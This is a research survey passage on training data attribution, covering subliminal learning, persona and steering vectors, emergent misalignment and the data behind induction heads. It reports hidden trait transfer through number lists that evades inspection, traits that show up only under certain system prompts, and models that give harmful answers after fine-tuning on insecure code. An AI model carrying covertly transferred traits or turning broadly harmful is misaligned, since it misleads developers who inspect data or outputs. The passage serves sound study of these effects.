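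At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient from copying with the gradient that would have improved digit recognition. The average cosine between them was only 0.0075, and on about a fifth of the steps it was not positive. But when they removed the shared component wherever it was positive, accuracy fell to 10 percent, while the students copied the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that a tiny but persistent overlap caused the students to learn digit recognition, at least in a small classifier. TracIn also multiplies gradients in this way, so it measures a relevant quantity, but an overlap this small would be hard to spot in any single example.

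### Transfer between different models

In the original experiments, the effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same base model. The theorem shows that a shared starting point is sufficient under its assumptions, but not that it is necessary. Tang and colleagues therefore trained thousands of small students from the Pythia and OLMo families on numbers from various teachers. They counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

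| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
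| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance would rarely put more than about 6 percent of students above every control in any of these rows. Transfer between different models is therefore real, but usually much weaker. The medians overstate its strength because they leave out the students that failed to beat the controls. In Pythia, the largest gains between different models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability.

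Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. This preserved 40 to 92 percent of the same-model effect in Pythia and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. The signal therefore seems to be partly in these frequencies in Pythia, and mostly in the order or context of the numbers in OLMo. A statistician who counted the numbers might notice unusual frequencies, but nothing in the counts would suggest an animal.

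### What the student learns

In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed early on that a model's output weights link certain words to certain numbers, so that raising the probability of "087" also raises that of "owl". Schrodi and colleagues later found in experiments that students still acquired the trait without the linked numbers, which weakened this explanation. They traced most of the signal to a few positions where teachers with different favourites would have written different numbers.

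*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how such numbers can convey a preference. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's representations in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector. Training adds the same direction to the student's representations because it makes the teacher's numbers slightly easier to predict. The direction also affects the student's answers about animals.

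To test this, they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, which eliminated nearly all of the effect on students. Resetting the corresponding direction in a trained student to its original value removed more than half of the preference. Across 16 animals, how well a direction could steer the untrained Qwen2.5-7B correlated at 0.75 with how strongly students acquired the preference. The preference did not transfer at all for four animals whose directions had no effect on the model's stated favourite. The account also helps explain the weak transfer between models, since directions from OLMo made Qwen's numbers harder to predict.

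A single direction is probably not the whole explanation. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained on unrelated data got better at counting letters, reaching 59.8 percent accuracy, while the best steering vector raised accuracy only from 27.3 to 48.8 percent. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found the expected direction in students whose teachers had been given a steering vector, but not in those whose teachers had been given an instruction. Their results may differ from those of Blank and colleagues partly because they took their directions from questions about each animal, while Blank and colleagues took theirs from the instruction itself.

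Researchers also dispute how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computation by training only a small addition to the weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 percent with an empty system prompt. The untrained model mentioned them in 9 percent.

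Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, answers the first point by showing that students can acquire the preference even when all their weights are trained, given a suitable learning rate and far more data. Tang and colleagues found the same in Pythia, so "artifact" is too strong a word. The effect still depends on the system prompt, so a test under one prompt can miss a trait that appears under another. Feng also found that the probability of "cat" rose steadily for a thousand training steps before the word began to appear in sampled answers, so a developer who only reads answers could also miss a trait.

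### Meaning, representation and effect

These experiments show that a training passage's meaning to a person is different from its effect on a particular model, which depends on that model's weights and on how it is trained. People who read a retrieved passage can easily confuse the two. A person can fully understand a list of numbers and still know nothing about its effect. A search for training text about owls would miss the lists because they don't mention owls. A representation similarity search would also miss them if the model represents them simply as numbers.

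One could hope that the model's own representations would reveal more than the text does. Runjin Chen and colleagues pursued this idea in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in representation space for a character trait such as flattery. To find one, they compared the model's average representation when its answers showed the trait with the average when they did not. For a training answer with representation r and a persona vector v, the projection is

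r·v / ‖v‖.

To make a forecast, Chen and colleagues averaged the projections over the training answers and subtracted the average for the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the averages were 2.3 and 0.8 (invented numbers), the difference of 1.5 would suggest that fine-tuning will push the model towards the trait. They found that these projections predicted how far models shifted after fine-tuning. The forecast improves on reading the data because it uses the model's own representations, and it needs no training run.

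Such a forecast requires a usable direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions taken from early in a model's training could still steer the finished model. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure fails to find a direction for some traits, although a related fine-tuned model can sometimes supply one. The forecast also requires choosing which traits to check. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so the teacher's trait may be the wrong choice.

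Subliminal learning is a harder test, and projection seems to fail on it. Hadley and Gultepe gave the teacher's numbers to the untrained model and found no correlation between its representations and the direction for the teacher's animal. The model's gradients did correlate with that direction when the teacher had been given a steering vector, but not when the teacher had been given an instruction. They used directions for animals instead of persona vectors, but the comparison is of the same kind.

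The two-weight model suggests why gradients can succeed where representations fail. Before training, the student's output of 0 and its target of 1 are both unrelated to owls, but the gradient moves both weights, and one of them controls the liking for owls. The gradient describes how fitting the data would change the model, which a representation of how the model currently processes the data does not. Blank and colleagues instead add a trait's direction to the model and see whether the training data become easier to predict. This worked on number lists when the same model had written them, but it still requires suspecting the right trait.

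Even after training, a model's representations can mislead, because they can show which subject was transferred without showing the attitude towards it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. The shift was about the same whether the teacher loved or hated the trait. Yet students whose teacher loved crimson named it as their favourite colour 65 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students whose teacher hated it.

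### Narrow data with broad effects

In other cases the content is visible, but its effect is surprisingly broad. Emergent misalignment is the best-known example. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Nief and colleagues note that others have reproduced this across several model families and sizes. A reviewer could see that the code was insecure, but would have had little reason to expect the model's general behavior to change. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's representations of the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The harm is uneven, and part of that pattern therefore seems to come from the original model, not just the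 new data.

An example's effect also depends on the rest of the training set. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) shows that the same examples can have little effect in one training set and much more in another, so their effects do not simply add up. A forecast that scores each example separately and averages the results, as the projection does, cannot represent this dependence.

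## Tracing attention heads to the training text that formed them

Induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences, are easier to trace to training data than a model's preference for owls, because researchers know what these heads do and can measure how well they do it. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) searched for the training texts that formed particular heads in small language models, then retrained the models without those texts.

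### How an induction head copies

If the tokens A B appeared earlier in a text and the current token is A, an induction head makes B more likely. Suppose that a story has mentioned "Zelda Quill" and the latest word is "Zelda" again (with each word as one token):

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head has added to each token's representation a record of the token before it. The representation of "Quill" therefore includes a record of "Zelda".
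2. At the second "Zelda", the induction head's query matches keys that carry a record of "Zelda", so most of its attention goes to "Quill".
3. The head copies "Quill" from there and raises its logit.

This works for any pair of tokens, so researchers can test it with random ones. Chen and colleagues drew 8 to 20 random tokens, repeated the sequence once, and measured how much each token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first. The head's induction score is the average over 100 such sequences, and a score of 1 would mean that all the attention went to those tokens. In their smallest model, the main head's score rose sharply between training steps 1,200 and 2,000.

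### Scoring text by its effect on one head

Chen and colleagues started from an influence function but replaced the loss on a query with a measure f of how well one head does its job, and took gradients only for that head's weights:

score(z) = −∇L(z) · H⁻¹∇f.

Here L(z) is the loss on training text z, and f is the amount the head itself adds to the logits of the correct tokens in repeated random sequences. H is the Hessian for the head's weights, approximated with EK-FAC. The score is positive if a training step on z would make the head better at copying.

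The restriction saves a lot of computation because one head in a model with 14 million parameters has only about 16,000 weights. But the score misses indirect effects. For example, a text could help the induction head by improving the previous-token head it depends on, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their formula would not count this.

### Deleting and repeating the high-scoring texts

The retraining experiments used the four smallest Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters. For the smallest model, Chen and colleagues scored all 1,024,000 texts from steps 1,000 to 1,999 and picked the 100,000 highest-scoring ones. In one run, they ignored the gradients from these texts. In another, they inserted extra copies of the texts at step 900, equivalent to about 100 training steps.

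Deleting the high-scoring texts, which were at most 10 percent of those scored, delayed or weakened the head at all four sizes. Repeating those texts made the head form sooner. Deleting or repeating the same number of random texts had almost no effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads. These experiments provide much better evidence than a ranking alone, because the researchers changed the data and observed the predicted change inside the model.

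Many of the top texts look like junk. One is an XML file of colour settings with long, nearly identical consecutive strings. Others are computer code, LaTeX (a markup language for mathematics), database rows, and the repeated letters "Aczg". All of them offer many chances to predict the next token by copying, so given what the head does, it makes sense that they would help. But visible repetition doesn't fully explain their effect. Chen and colleagues also inserted texts matched to the chosen ones for repeated pairs and triples of tokens, subject area and other properties, and these had a weaker effect.

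In the smallest model, the texts chosen for one induction head also affected the other induction heads, but they scored about ten times lower for most other kinds of head. In the largest of the four models, some heads got weaker while others got stronger, so a single head's score may overstate how much the model's copying changed.

### What set the pace and what was the cause

The heads eventually reached similar scores with or without the high-scoring texts, so the texts affected when the heads formed but did not determine whether they formed. High-scoring texts were spread evenly through the period studied, and texts from earlier or later steps could replace those from the steps when the head was forming. The head's score still rose noticeably when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95 percent of the texts in that period.

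They conclude that induction heads are a product of the general training distribution. Their deletions can't fully establish this, because the remaining 90 percent of the texts still contained plenty of repetition. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, where they varied the share of training chunks that contained a repeated word pair. When only 30 percent did, no induction heads formed. None formed either when the model processed 16 or fewer tokens at a time, presumably because such a short stretch rarely repeats a pair.

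Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, estimated how each part of a 3-million-parameter model would respond to slightly more weight on a given token in its context. They used these estimates to choose which tokens to reweight before training began. Giving more weight to the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit made the circuit form sooner, while giving them less weight delayed or prevented its formation.

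Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a billion-parameter model on ordinary text but ignored the loss on the 32 percent of tokens that copying an earlier pair would have predicted correctly. After 5,000 steps, the model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for a normal model. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random left the figure at 94 percent. Over the whole of training, only one of the model's 128 heads ever scored above 0.8, compared with 12 in the normal model.

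A model can train without 95 percent of its texts for a while and still develop an induction head, but it mostly fails to learn copying if training ignores the third of tokens that copying predicts. The head forms because of a property found throughout the corpus, so no short list of documents could account for it.

Aoyama and colleagues also found that the timing is predictable. With B for the number of sequences in each training step and C for their length in tokens, the heads begin to form after about

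574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

training tokens. The size of the model made no significant difference. The formula matched the observed timing closely (a correlation of 0.986), in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

### Copying and in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text in its input to improve later predictions, for instance by picking up a task from a few examples. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads might be the main source of this ability, partly because the heads and the ability appear at the same time in training. It described the evidence as stronger for small models than for large ones.

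Chen and colleagues present their experiments as direct causal evidence for the proposal. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the first 50. A lower number means the model gains more from the preceding text. Deleting the texts that helped induction heads made this measure worse, and repeating those texts improved it.

However, the measure largely reflects copying. Şahin and colleagues trained a model that learned little copying. A very similar measure got worse during its training, yet the model could still learn other things from examples. For instance, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model has to produce "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt. On 34 tasks broadly like this, the low-copying model averaged 19.5 percent, about the same as the normal model's 20.6 percent. When the right answer never appeared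 among the examples, the low-copying model did better than the normal one, at 22.1 percent against 15.1 percent. On tokens that copying could not predict, the loss-based measure showed no significant difference between the two models.

The result from Chen and colleagues therefore supports a link between induction heads and copying from context, but provides little evidence about learning a task from examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) switched off different heads and found that few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads, which represent the task the examples demonstrate. Chen and colleagues also concede that the data changes could have improved the measure without acting through the induction heads.

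This matters for their proposal to speed up training with artificial text. They had a language model extract about 900 patterns from the high-scoring texts and write programs that generate similar ones. Inserting the generated texts raised induction scores by 10 to 16 percent without visibly harming general language modelling. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried a cruder version, mixing repeated random sequences into the training text of models with 130 million to a billion parameters. This strengthened induction heads in the smaller models but did not reliably improve few-shot learning, and it worsened perplexity at every size (14.9 against 14.1 in the largest).

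Sabry and Belz then switched off the strongest induction heads in the billion-parameter models. Scores on simple few-shot tasks fell by 20 percent in the model trained only on natural text, and by 9 to 15 percent in those also trained on the added sequences. The sequences had apparently produced heads that the models relied on less. The sequences were meaningless, so more varied artificial text might work better.

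### What happened at 1 and 7 billion parameters

Chen and colleagues also applied their scores to OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, which took 80 and 384 GPU-hours respectively. They looked at the top texts but did not retrain either model because of the cost, so it is unknown whether deleting those texts would delay induction heads in models of this size. Şahin and colleagues showed that copying in a billion-parameter model depends on repeated pairs, but they didn't test any list of influential documents.

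The top texts for the OLMo models included alphabetical word lists, numbered episodes of a series, and a table of months and values. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models respond to more abstract kinds of repetition. They may be right, but they show only about five short excerpts per model, and OLMo's training data also differs from Pythia's.

### From one head to a trait

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) make a similar change to the influence function to explain behaviour. They replace the loss on a query with v·a(x), where a(x) is the model's representation of a test answer x at one layer and v is a direction for a trait, such as a persona vector for "evil". The direction can also be a sparse autoencoder feature. A high score means training on the example would push the representation further along v. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they don't restrict the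 gradients to a single head.

Concept Influence was tested on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using four fine-tuning sets in which half the answers were bad, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. After every example was scored, the highest-scoring ones were removed and the models were fine-tuned again. A language model then rated how evil their answers were. Removing examples by Concept Influence changed the evil score more reliably than removing them by ordinary influence functions. With insecure code, fine-tuning on the full set gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while fine-tuning on only the most influential examples gave a score about ten times as high.

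Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions each take nearly 20 minutes to score 1,000 examples. Kowal and colleagues show that projecting onto a persona vector, which is much faster, roughly approximates Concept Influence. The derivation drops the Hessian and a term for how much a weight change that affects the training text would also affect the test answer. In the two-weight model of subliminal learning, that term is 1 for the student that comes to like owls and −1 for the model that comes to dislike them, so a method that omits it cannot distinguish the two.

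The experiments fit this criticism. Simply projecting each training answer onto the direction took 57 seconds and often worked well when the training data resembled the test questions. But when the bad answers were mistakes in school mathematics, it sometimes completely failed to find the examples that made the model more evil. On a real dataset of conversations, the same filter performed best. Fine-tuning on the 5 percent of examples it ranked safest gave the model the same conversational ability as fine-tuning on all of them, with an evil score of 0.8 instead of 2.3. Some of that improvement may come from training on less data, because evil scores rose with the amount used.

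### Sentences that teach grammar indirectly

Language models can learn grammatical patterns that are rare or absent in their training text, so other sentences must help to teach them. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions to find these sentences. For 15 patterns, they took pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and the same sentence with "sketches". With m for the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one, their query loss was

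log(1 + e^(−m)),

which is small when the model clearly prefers the correct sentence.

They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each pattern, they used hand-written rules to set aside the sentences that contain it, then removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest and trained again from scratch. For every pattern and model, accuracy fell further than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, with a median extra loss of about 12 percentage points. Removing the 60,000 sentences chosen for another pattern typically lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the influential sentences were not just generally useful.

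Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest for shared words did less damage. The influential sentences shared little more vocabulary with the test pairs than random sentences did, but they were typically 4.7 times as likely to share parts of the pattern's structure. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helps with pairs where a relative clause separates the subject from "themselves", although it has no relative clause. Some of the evidence is hardly indirect, though. "Those products" counts as indirect evidence for "this sketch" only because "products" is not on the benchmark's list of nouns.

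For the five patterns that appear in enough sentences, removing 60,000 of those sentences also lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect examples did. But Dai and colleagues chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their high influence, so the comparison doesn't show that direct examples matter less. The largest losses also tended to be on patterns that the models had barely learned. On one of these patterns, the models preferred the correct sentence only 31 percent of the time before any removal.

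Dai and colleagues left their sentences out throughout training, whereas Chen and colleagues deleted texts only while the heads were forming. Dai and colleagues mainly compare their two models after the same number of passes through the data, so some of the lost accuracy could be due to slower learning that further training would make up for.
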